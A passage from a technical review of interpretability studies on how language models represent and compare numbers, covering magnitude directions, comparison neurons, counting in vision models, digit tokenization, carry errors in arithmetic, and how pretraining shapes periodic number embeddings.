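where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are functions that rise with them, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two directions almost at right angles (their cosine similarity is −0.08). If both sizes were along the same direction, as suits addition, the vector would hold only their sum, which doesn't show which number is larger. With separate directions, later neurons can weigh one number against the other. The original direction $u$ is more closely aligned with $v_2$ than $v_1$ is, so the head not only moves the first number but also turns it away from the second.

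### Twelve neurons that compare

The model compares the two numbers in two steps, although a single weighted sum over this plane would be enough to determine which is larger. In the MLP of layer 14, six neurons respond only in limited regions, for example when one number is in a certain range or when the two are close together. Some compare the numbers within their region, while others only identify the region. In layer 15, another six neurons combine these local results and respond positively whenever the second number is larger and negatively otherwise, over the whole range. Their output sets the position along one direction, which works as a binary flag for the answer.

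Hindupur and colleagues picked these 12 neurons from the 37,888 in the two layers by estimating how much each one contributes to the effect of a patch. When they froze the 12 at their original values, patching the plane had much less effect.

The table shows interchange accuracy in percent when the two runs differ in the first number or in the second. A dash means the researchers did not test the combination.

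| What the patch swaps | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| $u$, at the first number | 94.0 | – |
| $v_1$, in the output of head 14 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| $v_1$, just before the MLP of layer 14 | 71.0 | – |
| $v_2$, at the second number | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| The plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 81.0 | 94.8 |
| The answer flag after layer 15 | 100.0 | 65.5 |
| Whole vector at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2 | – |
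| Whole vector at the second number, layer 13 | 0.0 | 98.0 |

The plane has two of the vector's 3,584 dimensions, yet it does nearly as well as the whole vector after layer 14, which scores 82.5% and 98.5%. The answer flag does worse when the second number differs, but the researchers fitted it only on cases where the first number differed.

These scores count only the first digit of the answer. Scoring the whole number instead lowers the result for the whole-vector patch at the second number from 98.0% to 11.5%, because the model often mixes digits from two numbers. In one example, the patch came from (55, 70) and went into (55, 33), and the model answered 30, taking the 3 from 33 and the 0 from 70. Swapping $v_2$ alone doesn't cause this mixing, and its score barely changes, from 79.0% to 78.5%. The vector therefore holds the last digit, but not along the direction that the comparison uses.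 The model still needs the digits to output the winner, so size alone isn't enough for the whole task.

The 7.2% in the table is harder to explain. The first number's whole vector includes its position along $u$, so we would expect swapping the whole vector to work at least as well as swapping that one coordinate, but it almost never works. Perhaps other parts of the vector normally counteract $u$, and the patch succeeds by creating a combination that does not occur in ordinary text. If so, the 94% overstates how much the model relies on $u$. A second search from a different starting point found nearly the same direction, so the direction isn't an accident of training. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the search method can find shortcuts. They also say that their patches show which directions are sufficient to change the answer, but that the model might not need those directions.

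The model extends the method to three numbers. At the second and third numbers, it computes whether that number is the largest so far. At the end of the prompt, an attention head in layer 20 attends to the largest number. Patches seldom changed the answer here, so this account is based on smaller changes in the scores.

### Size or the leading digit

Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, so the researchers chose only pairs with different leading digits, which let the first token of the answer show which number the model had picked. The numbers in each pair were at least 10 apart. In every pair, the tens digit alone determines which number is larger.

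The results therefore can't show whether $u$ tracks the number's size or mainly its tens digit, which have a correlation of 0.994 over the numbers from 10 to 99. Hindupur and colleagues also moved the vector around the plane in steps and found that the answer changed as expected, but they used only one value for each leading digit (15, 25 and so on up to 95). Their test with three-digit numbers, where $u$ scored 86% in one run and 80% in another, again used pairs with different leading digits.

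The model must be able to use the last digit somewhere, because it also answers correctly on the two-digit pairs that share a leading digit, about 10% of the total. It could do so with the same direction, if $u$ is precise enough to separate 45 from 47, or with a separate mechanism that compares last digits when the first ones match. Patching between pairs such as (47, 45) and (42, 45) and scoring the second digit of the answer would distinguish these possibilities.

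Comparing two numbers that are far apart doesn't seem to need a component that repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. It is still unclear whether comparing close numbers needs one.

### Close numbers in different notations

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* deals with harder comparisons, such as 5.7 × 10² against 580. The researchers trained linear probes on seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The size probe for Mistral-7B fitted synthetic prompts almost perfectly, with a median error of 2.3%, but reached an $R^2$ of only 0.51 on scientific papers. The researchers suggest that numbers play many roles in real text, and that the model may represent their size in a different subspace for each role. Even on the synthetic prompts, a probe trained on ordinary decimals did badly on scientific notation ($R^2$ = 0.56), and one trained on scientific notation did worse on decimals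 ($R^2$ = 0.34). A probe that fits one kind of prompt well may therefore have found something specific to that kind of prompt.

The researchers then used the probes to read the size of each number in a pair and checked which reading was higher. Accuracy started to fall when the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and was no better than chance when they were within about 15%. That is worse than an error of 2.3% would suggest, so the readings must be less precise for most models or for these pairs.

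A probe trained directly to predict whether the first number was larger did better than comparing two size readings. It read the vector at the end of the prompt and was more than 95% accurate in the higher layers. It also got worse for close numbers, but in four of the seven models it stayed far more accurate than the comparison of size readings. Those models seem to compare the numbers using more precise information than a linear size probe can recover. That information could be digits, periodic components or a better size direction, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

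The models make little use of this result when they answer. With one solved example in the prompt, they chose the larger of two numbers in different notations only 50 to 70% of the time, although they made no errors when both were in the same notation. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always picked the second number. GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time, but it also made more mistakes when the numbers were close.

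Fine-tuning on the task raised the open models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. Adding a training objective that made the comparison easier for a probe to read raised it to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. An objective that made the sizes easier to read did not improve accuracy. This suggests that these models did not need a sharper size component, but the researchers did not change the internal vectors while a model was answering, so they can't say which information it uses.

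### Quantities with units

Units add another step, because the larger numeral can belong to the smaller quantity. A model asked whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer could convert both to a common scale and compare them there. In logarithms to base ten, the correct answer depends on the sign of

$$\log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s_1 - \log s_2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numerals and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m the total is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is longer, but only just.

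*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on lengths and masses. Accuracy was high when this total was far from zero and dropped sharply near it. The researchers also predicted a model's preference between the two answers from different sets of cues. The table gives the share of variance each set explained for Qwen3-4B on metric lengths. Close cases are those where the total is between −0.2 and 0.2, so one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

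| Cues | All cases | Close cases |
|---|---|---|
| The correct total | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each quantity on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences between numerals and between units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The last row uses far less information than the others, since it ignores how much larger each numeral or unit is, but it predicts the model's preferences best, especially in close cases. When two close lengths have different metric units, the larger numeral always comes with the smaller unit, so the two cues conflict. The model apparently gives each cue a fairly fixed weight and doesn't compute the actual lengths precisely enough to settle the conflict.

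The researchers also searched for subspaces that hold the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units, and patched each with its value from another prompt. In every layer they reported, this changed the answer as predicted more often than patching the two quantities on a common scale did. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where the model has processed both quantities. The subspaces had 1,024 dimensions in total, so the result provides little evidence about whether the numeral difference comes from a single size direction.

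The model uses approximate size to compare numbers, but in a cruder form than the smooth number line that probes recover. Qwen2.5's neurons first compare numbers within limited ranges, which is more consistent with this cruder form than a single exact subtraction would be.

### The parallel with human number sense

Psychologists distinguish two systems that people use for numbers. Hu and colleagues describe an approximate number system, which is evolutionarily old and estimates quantities, and a symbolic system, which calculates exactly with learned symbols. Estimates from the approximate system produce a distance effect, in which people compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2, and a ratio effect, in which comparisons get slower as the ratio between the numbers approaches 1.

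A network takes the same time for both comparisons, so Hu and colleagues measured the similarity between two numbers' vectors instead of reaction time. They found both effects in how the vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 are arranged. The models may or may not use that arrangement to compare numbers.

Cacioli tested models' behaviour by asking which of two expressions represents a larger quantity, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", so that they couldn't simply compare digits. Llama 3 8B was right 75.2% of the time when one quantity was 5% larger than the other, and 89.2% when it was three times as large. From these comparisons he estimated each model's Weber fraction, the relative difference at which it can reliably tell two quantities apart, as 0.20 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen2.5. Both are within the range he cites for people, 0.10 to 0.25, but the uncertainty is large, with an interval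 of 0.04 to 1.5 for Qwen. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

The same effect appears in a model trained without any real text. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network with 300 million parameters on synthetic sequences, then put up to 8,192 solved comparisons of three-digit numbers in its prompt. With that many examples, it picked the larger number 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when the ratio was 14 to 15. When the task was to judge whether the sum of two numbers exceeds a third, its accuracy fell from 93% to 62% as the sum and the third number got closer. The researchers compare this to preschool children, who can judge approximate sums before they learn to calculate.

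Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich made sure that the model couldn't solve the addition task by counting digits or by comparing only one of the two numbers with the third. But a ratio effect doesn't require a smooth sense of size. A model that compares only the first digits of two three-digit numbers, and guesses when they match, would also show one. At a ratio of 1 to 2 the first digits always differ, so the model would always be right. At 14 to 15 they differ in about 35% of cases, if the smaller number is spread evenly over its possible range. Guessing on the rest gives an accuracy of 68%, the same as the measured result. The researchers did not look inside the network, so either a smooth sense of size or a first-digit comparison could explain its answers to the comparison task.

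### Estimating how many objects are in a picture

Pictures separate size from digits more cleanly, because an image of 75 stones contains no numeral. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count black stones on a Go board. The model learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training boards had at most 49 black stones. It never gave the right number for boards with 50 to 99 black stones. It usually answered 49, gave a small number such as 5 or 6, or gave no answer.

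The same model could often judge whether a board and a list of characters had equal counts. It was more than 70% accurate on boards with 50 to 99 stones, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy began to fall towards the middle of that range and was at chance from 100 to 120. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has a sense of quantity that it can't put into words. The result shows at least that some information about the count reaches the part of the model that makes the comparison. How precise that information must be depends on how far apart the counts in the unequal pairs were, since a rough estimate is enough to tell 60 from 90.

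They also read a "hidden number" from the image vectors that matched the true count almost perfectly. To get it, they trained a probe to predict whether each point on the board has a black stone, then added up the predictions. The probe therefore shows that the image vectors encode where each black stone is, but the counting happens in the sum, which is not part of the model.

In a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrong counts of stones were spread widely around the right answer, as estimates would be, while wrong counts of characters were mostly off by one. The same model can therefore estimate in one format and count almost exactly in another.

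Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NumerosityVLM*, asked seven models to choose the number of objects in an image from 12 options between 1 and 100. The best, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right 84% of the time. The larger options were far apart (29, 46, 74 and 100), so this too is partly a test of estimation. Models tended to choose numbers that were too low for the images with the most objects. The researchers could read the count from early layers of the image encoder in all the models they probed, and they link the differences in accuracy mainly to the language part of each model. Removing colour and texture from the objects made little difference to the weaker models, most of which kept choosing the same few numbers whatever the image showed.

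*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asked people and models to estimate the proportion of squares in an image that were black. Models that reason before answering came closer to the human estimates than models that answer directly, which chose much higher proportions. The study measured only the answers, so it gives no information about the models' internal vectors.

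### Prompts that ask for an estimate

In the most direct test of estimation in text, Cacioli asked models "Without calculating exactly, which is larger?" about pairs such as 47% of 89 and 38% of 112. Llama 3 was right 57.9% of the time and Mistral 69.0%. A model that relied on rough sizes should do better when the two quantities are further apart, but neither model did meaningfully better on such pairs. Cacioli suggests that Mistral may have outperformed Llama 3 because it tried to calculate the exact values despite the instruction.

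Cacioli tested whether the models use their size component in two other tasks. He learned little from plain comparisons of digits, because the models got nearly all of them right and patching had little room to change the answers. He then used expressions such as "three dozen". In layer 5 of Llama, shifting the vector along a probe's direction for log-magnitude changed the probability of an answer by 0.028 on average, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. In layer 23, where the distances between numbers fitted a logarithmic scale best, the change was only 0.001. He concludes that the model doesn't use the size component in the layer where it is clearest.

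Timing could also explain this result. Qwen2.5 has finished its comparison by layer 15 of 28, so if Llama works in a similar way, a change in layer 23 of 32 comes too late to affect the answer. The probe's direction may also be wrong. Cacioli fitted it to 26 numbers using vectors with 4,096 entries, which allows a perfect fit in every layer, and many other directions would have fitted just as well.

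None of these studies removed the periodic components while a model compared or estimated. Zhou and colleagues' filter, which they used on addition in GPT-2-XL, could show whether estimation depends on the periodic components if it were applied to prompts such as "Roughly how much is 48 + 53?" Single-token numbers would be best, because a tokenizer that splits 48 into 4 and 8 gives the model a rough size by separating out the tens digit.

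## Numbers split across several tokens

In models that split numbers into digits, such as Qwen and Gemma, the vector at the 5 in "15 + 93 =" can represent 15 only after attention has brought in the 1. The model later writes 108 in three passes, one per digit. Models with multi-digit tokens have the same problem with longer numbers. Llama 3, for example, needs at least three tokens for a seven-digit number.

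Splitting a number also changes when the model needs each kind of information. To write 108 as one token, Llama needs both the size and the last digit in the same forward pass. A model that writes one digit at a time needs only a rough size, somewhere near 110, to write the 1, and it can work out the 8 two passes later.

### Giving each digit its place

A model can determine whether the 5 in 5678 stands for 5, 50 or 5,000 only at later positions, after it has read how many digits follow. Štefánik and colleagues tested how much of a long number reaches its last token. They put numbers of two to six tokens into BBC news articles and used their wave-based probe to try to read every piece from the final vector. The piece just before the last was almost always readable, but pieces several tokens back were not. A model therefore probably has to attend to a long number's earlier tokens to use it.

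Models sometimes misalign long numbers when adding them. Bie and colleagues found many answers whose first digits matched the sum of the misaligned numbers. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one. These shifts match the longest number token that each model appears to use. GPT-5, which has three-digit tokens, was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. A three-place shift preserves a number's digits but makes it 1,000 times too large or too small relative to the other number.

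### Looking one digit ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) used linear probes to test how much of a sum three models represent when they begin to write it. The models added two three-digit numbers. In Llama 3 8B, which writes the whole answer as one token, the probes read all three digits well. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, the probes read the hundreds digit well, the tens digit less well, and the units digit correctly at most 24% of the time.

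The researchers propose that these models use only the next column to the right to predict whether a digit receives a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the units column carries. The tens column alone doesn't determine whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4. Consistent with this proposal, Mistral and Gemma made most of their first-digit errors on problems of this kind.

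Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule would get 97.4% of first digits right, close to the measured 94.6 to 98.0%. But their calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. A total of 9 comes from 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs, so the rule should be right only about 95% of the time. Gemma scored 97.1% without a solved example and 98.0% with one, so it must get some information from the units column, even if a probe can't read the units digit reliably. A rough size for a sum such as 47 + 55 would be enough, since it often shows whether the total passes 100.

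### The second digit in Gemma 4

Juan and colleagues found that a newer model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, represents the second digit of an answer before it writes the first. They gave it sums and differences with results from 0 to 99, either as text or as a picture. At the last position of the prompt, in layer 43, they replaced the contents of their 22-dimensional subspace with those from another problem. The model then wrote the other problem's complete answer in 69 to 86% of cases, depending on the task.

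The output layer has one vector for each of the ten digits. The choice of digit depends only on the differences between their scores, so nine directions are enough to determine it. Nine of the 22 dimensions contain all the overlap with those directions, and the other 13 have no direct effect on which digit comes next.

To find out what the 13 hidden dimensions do, the researchers mixed two answers. In one example, they started from 17 + 14 = 31 and replaced the nine output dimensions with those from a problem with the answer 52, and the 13 hidden dimensions with those from a problem with the answer 57. Across such mixtures, the model wrote the number from the hidden part (here 57) in 69.2% of cases. When both parts came from the problem with the answer 52, it wrote 52 in 79.9% of cases. The first digit was equally likely in both conditions. In a follow-up, the researchers supplied the shared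 first digit, and the hidden part's units digit was the most likely next token in 77.6% of cases. Attention carries the information about this digit to the next position, where the change reaches the output directions only from layer 45 on, after attention has read the altered vector.

The hidden part seems to contain more than the units digit. After aligning it between tasks, Juan and colleagues could pick the right number out of 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, whereas knowing only the last digit would give about 45%. But no answer in the study had more than two digits, so the next digit was always the last, and the result doesn't show that Gemma 4 represents digits further ahead than the older models do. Ministral 3 14B showed the same division, although swaps there produced the complete answer in only 30 to 40% of cases.

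### How far the circles carry over

The same study provides the strongest evidence against the idea that all models encode numbers as circles. The 11 most wave-like directions recovered only 23% of the full effect in Gemma 4, against 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's other 11 directions recovered 7%, so the model needs both sets together. The researchers also tried to set the answer by moving the vector along the waves. In Llama, the intended number became the most likely answer in 52% of attempts. In Gemma, this happened about 5% of the time, at every layer and position they tried.

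From layer 35 of Gemma 4 onward, a plot of the period-10 component shows the results arranged in a circle by last digit. However, the model doesn't seem to rely on that circle very much when it answers.

The gap between 84% and 23% exaggerates the difference, though. Llama's subspace had only 16 directions, so 11 directions made up more than two thirds of it, compared with half of Gemma's. Gemma also had to get two consecutive digits right to score. The failure of direct steering is harder to explain in this way.

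Štefánik and colleagues call sinusoidal representations almost perfectly universal, but all the models they compared have a single token for each number from 0 to 999. The claim is well supported for models with this kind of tokenizer. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits, so they have no single embedding of 47 in which to look for a wave. Models that split numbers can still form circles, and Fu and colleagues produced them by training small models on multi-token addition. However, in a model that splits digits, such as Gemma 4, a probe might read the ring and still miss most of what controls the answer.

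Similar caution applies to Gemma 2 2B. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) plotted the model's vectors for 800 sums of three-digit numbers and coloured them by the hundreds digit of the result. The digits showed no visible order in layer 15 but formed a ring by layer 25 of 26. A probe that reads the digit as an angle was about 92% accurate in the last few layers, as good as a small neural network, but one that reads it as a position along a line failed.

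This ring appears just as the model is about to write the hundreds digit, when the vector has to distinguish ten output tokens. If the vectors for the ten digits point in independent directions, some flat projection will place them on a circle in any order, so the angle probe could succeed without a real ring. Training the probe on a scrambled order of digits would be a useful control. The PCA plot is better evidence of a ring, because PCA doesn't use the digit labels. But Wen and colleagues found a different layout in the last layer of Qwen3-4B, where the digits run in sequence from 0 to 9, with 0 and 9 far apart.

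### Circuits for units, tens and hundreds

Even models that output three digits at once seem to handle them separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They call the neurons for each column a circuit. These circuits overlap little, but in Llama 3 8B they take up about 60% of the neurons in the layers studied.

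The researchers then swapped one circuit's activity between problems. Moving the units circuit's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. The table shows the percentage of swaps that changed the model's answer exactly as intended.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

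These figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the selection threshold that worked best for each circuit.

The circuits contain largely the same information as the two-part code, sorted by digit place. The units circuit handles the remainder modulo 10, and the hundreds circuit handles approximate size. Baeumel and colleagues looked at some of the most selective neurons and found one in the units circuit that responds to even results and one in the hundreds circuit that responds to results from 900 to 999. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* would count both as simple heuristics.

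The tens circuit is harder to fit into a code made of a rough size and a last digit. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers moved the units circuit from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578, which changes the last digit to 2. If Llama combined that 2 with a rough size of 578, it should answer 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. Over all problems of this kind with random digits, the nearest number would have the old tens digit as often as a tens digit one higher. But answers that kept the old tens digit, like 572, gained much more probability. Llama therefore appears to determine the tens digit separately. It could do this with slower circles like those of periods 20, 50 and 100 in Llama 3.1. The digit circuits look like an implementation of the code with an extra part between the rough size and the last digit.

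The circuits are arranged differently in Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. When it is computing the hundreds digit, the hundreds circuit takes up 70 to 90% of the neurons in each late layer. The tens circuit is large only in layers 28 to 31, and there is no units circuit. This supports the idea that such models look one column ahead and don't compute the exact final digits until they reach them.

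### Carries in long sums

The carry in a long sum depends on columns that the model has not yet written, and Wen and colleagues call their combined contribution the carry potential. If $r_p$ is the total of the digits in column $p$, counting columns from the left, the potential and the correct digit are

$$\Phi_p = \frac{r_{p+1}}{10} + \frac{r_{p+2}}{100} + \dots \qquad s_p = \left(r_p + \lfloor \Phi_p \rfloor\right) \bmod 10$$

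The brackets around $\Phi_p$ mean rounding down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the potential is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A model that looks only one column ahead includes only the 0.9 term.

In their noisy quantisation model, the network estimates $\Phi$ with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$ and then rounds down. It writes a wrong digit when the error pushes the estimate across a whole number. If $f$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the probability of this is

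$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{f}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-f}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $z$. For Qwen3-4B and sums of three 10-digit numbers, the best fit is $\sigma \approx 0.05$. A potential of 1.02 would then lead to a wrong digit about 34% of the time, and a potential of 1.5 almost never. The fitted noise grows to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five, where even a potential of 1.5 would fail about 5% of the time.

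The noise model explains well why most wrong digits are off by one (93% of them in one test), but it predicts fewer errors than Qwen3-4B made. If the fractional parts are spread evenly, noise of 0.05 should make about 4% of digits wrong and leave around 64% of 11-digit answers fully correct. Qwen3-4B got 28% fully correct. The noise may be larger at some positions, or there may be other sources of error.

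Wen and colleagues also shifted vectors in the last layer from one group of answers towards the next, and borderline answers changed with smaller shifts than answers further from the boundary. This is weak evidence for a carry direction, because the two groups also differ in the digit the model is about to produce.

The last digit of a sum has no columns to its right, so the model has no carry to estimate and needs only an exact remainder. Wen and colleagues found that the first and last digits do not follow the usual error pattern. In several of the models Bie and colleagues tested, errors were also less common at the last borderline carry. Elsewhere, the model seems to fail at each borderline carry roughly independently. If a sum has $n$ borderline carries and the model fails at each with probability $p$, it answers correctly with probability about $(1-p)^n$. Around a fifth of all columns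 are borderline, so long sums tend to go wrong because the model slightly misjudges a size partway along.

### Products lose their middle digits

Bolton and colleagues tried the same noise model on 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. For two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, it fitted worse than a flat line, with an $R^2$ of −1.74. They suggest that carries in multiplication are too entangled for errors to cluster near whole numbers. The carry potential can reach 17 in a product of two-digit numbers but stays below 3 in a sum of three numbers.

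In their counts, the model gave about 3,000 wrong answers when multiplying numbers of up to two digits, and 2,920 of those had a wrong tens digit. When it multiplied two three-digit numbers, about three quarters of its wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit. In the longest products, 64% of the wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% of those in the hundred-thousands column were off by one.

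*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) also found mistakes near the middle. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained on products of three- to five-digit numbers, did best on the first and last digits and worst in between. Combining a rough size with an exact remainder would produce this pattern, because the size fixes the leading digits and the remainder fixes the last one, but so would almost any other method. The last digit of a product depends on only one pair of digits, while a middle digit depends on many pairs and on the carries from them.

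Models can also get the exact last digits wrong. In an example from *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), Llama 2 confidently predicted the first digit of 592 × 392 = 232,064 but not the last, although finding the last digit requires only 2 × 2. This may be partly because a model that writes one digit at a time has to recognise that it has reached the last one before it can use this shortcut.

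In Gemma 4, Juan and colleagues could read the approximate size of a product from slow waves in layers where a probe could not yet identify the exact number, though the correct product was often among the probe's top few candidates. The exact product became much easier to read around layer 35. This order is consistent with the model first representing a rough size that later layers make exact, but swapping the representation of a product changed the answer less reliably than swapping that of a sum.

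## How training produces the two components

A language model starts with random embeddings, so both components have to come from training. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL learned to estimate the size of a sum, but not its remainders, when they trained it from scratch on addition alone. After training on about 27,000 sums of numbers up to 260, it answered 94.44% of new sums correctly, compared with 99.74% for the pretrained version fine-tuned on the same data. Its wrong answers were often off by one, and neither its embeddings nor its layer outputs had spikes at short periods.

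GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, got only 53.95% of the sums right when trained from scratch. With frozen pretrained number embeddings and random starting values in all the other layers, it reached 100% in each of five runs and learned much faster.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to the periodic components in the pretrained embeddings. That is plausible, but those embeddings also contain size and anything else the model learned about numbers in pretraining. Filtering out the short-period components before freezing the embeddings would be a better test. Freezing random embeddings would also show how much of the gain comes from freezing alone.

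### Removing information from the training text

Models therefore learn something from pretraining that they don't learn from training on 27,000 sums. To find out what, Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and varied what the models could learn from it.

The most drastic version replaced every number in the text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. The number 47, for example, stayed as common as before but appeared in arbitrary places. The embeddings still had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but a linear classifier could no longer read any remainders from them.

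The spikes survive because how often numbers appear in text is also periodic, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 more often than their neighbours. An embedding that held only a number's frequency in text could help distinguish 50 from 47 but would be little help in distinguishing 47 from 43. To learn remainders, a model needs data on where each number occurs, not just how often.

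The other versions removed only part of this information:

- To break the link between numbers and words, the researchers left the words of each text in place and replaced its numbers with a run of numbers from other documents. The numbers still followed one another in a realistic order.
- To keep numbers apart, they left the text unchanged but divided it into segments with at most one, two or eight number tokens, and blocked attention between segments.
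- To limit context in general, they cut the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens, instead of the usual 1,024.

The table shows how well a linear classifier could then read the last digit, measured as kappa in percent.

| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
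| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn at random | near 0 |

The model evidently learns much about numbers from the surrounding words. With one number per segment, those words were all it could learn from, and it still scored 45.0 for the last digit and 85.9 for odd versus even. Other numbers help too, since the score rises as more of them share a segment. The score stays well above chance even when numbers are swapped and no longer match the words around them.

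The experiment doesn't separate these sources completely. The boundaries between segments lie halfway between numbers, so isolating the numbers also shortens the context, which lowers the score by itself. Isolating them also separates the pieces of any number longer than three digits. Some of the fall from 85.4 to 45.0 must therefore come from something other than the loss of neighbouring numbers. The two-token windows are surprisingly informative, given that the model predicts from only one preceding token. We don't know which phrases contain the information about remainders.

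Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of these models on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The model trained on normal text learned faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. They link this to the remainders that can be read from its representations, but training on random numbers would also have kept the other model from learning most other things about numbers, including which ones are close together.

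### Architecture and optimizer

Models trained on the same text can differ in how readable their remainders are. Fu and colleagues compared two optimizers, the widely used AdamW and the newer Muon, on a transformer and two networks that carry a running summary of the text forward. The table again shows kappa for the last digit.

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
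| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Muon did better for two of the networks and slightly worse for the third, so neither optimizer is better in general. The spectra were nearly identical for all six combinations of network and optimizer. An LSTM trained on the same text also had the spikes, but its remainders were unreadable until the researchers added residual connections.

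Two older methods that build word vectors from co-occurring words scored 27.1 and 29.3 on the same text. The transformer that saw only one number per segment beat both, so learning to predict the next token extracts more information about remainders than either method does.

It is still unclear why OLMo 2 32B, the exception that Kadlčík and colleagues found, did not learn regular waves.

### When addition does teach remainders

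Training on addition can produce periodic components, but whether it does depends on whether the numbers fit into one token. Zhou's GPT-2-XL did not develop them. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, and so up to three tokens, the models developed sharp spikes and almost perfectly readable remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers.

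The reason is that each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. Take 315,915 + 402,293 = 718,208, with three digits per token. Write the two numbers as $1000a_1 + a_0$ and $1000b_1 + b_0$. Their sum is

$$1000(a_1 + b_1) + (a_0 + b_0)$$

The first term is a multiple of 1,000 and can't affect the last three digits. The last token is therefore

$$c_0 = (a_0 + b_0) \bmod 1000$$

Here 915 + 293 is 1,208, so the last token is 208. The remaining 1,000 becomes a carry of 1 into the next token. The carry can't be larger, because $a_0 + b_0$ is at most 1,998. Every other token follows the same rule with the carry $\gamma_i$ added:

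$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

In the example, 315 + 402 + 1 gives 718. The derivation assumes that the tokens of the two numbers line up, but they don't always do so when a tokenizer groups digits from the left.

On a number line, the model would have to detect that 1,208 is too large and subtract 1,000 to reach 208. A clock hand with period 10 points the same way for both numbers, so it needs no correction. The same is true of any hand that completes a whole number of turns in 1,000 steps. A hand with period 7 would have to move, because dividing 1,208 by 7 leaves a remainder of 4, while dividing 208 by 7 leaves 5. The models also use the same matrix for their embeddings and their output, so any arrangement that helps them choose 208 as an answer also shapes the embedding of 208.

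Fu and colleagues base a slightly different argument on the total power at period 1,000 and its fractions. But for 1,000 numbers, those periods include every frequency in the spectrum, so a high total is not evidence for periods 2, 5 and 10 in particular. The wrapping argument is better, although it too allows many more periods than the models seem to mainly use.

If every number is a single token, there is no wrapping. The researchers also trained models on all 500,500 pairs of numbers whose sum is at most 999, for about a thousand passes. With Muon, the spectrum had peaks at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, one run suddenly began to solve new sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, and another never did. Remainders stayed unreadable in every run. Zhou's GPT-2-XL also learned from single-token sums, which probably explains why it had no spikes.

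The single-token models also had far fewer distinct training problems. To check whether this was the cause, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One split numbers into groups of three digits, and the other gave most numbers a single token. Only the three-digit tokenizer produced the spikes and readable remainders. This is better evidence that the tokenizer matters, but it isn't perfect. With nearly a million number tokens, each one appears much less often in training.

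### Other number bases

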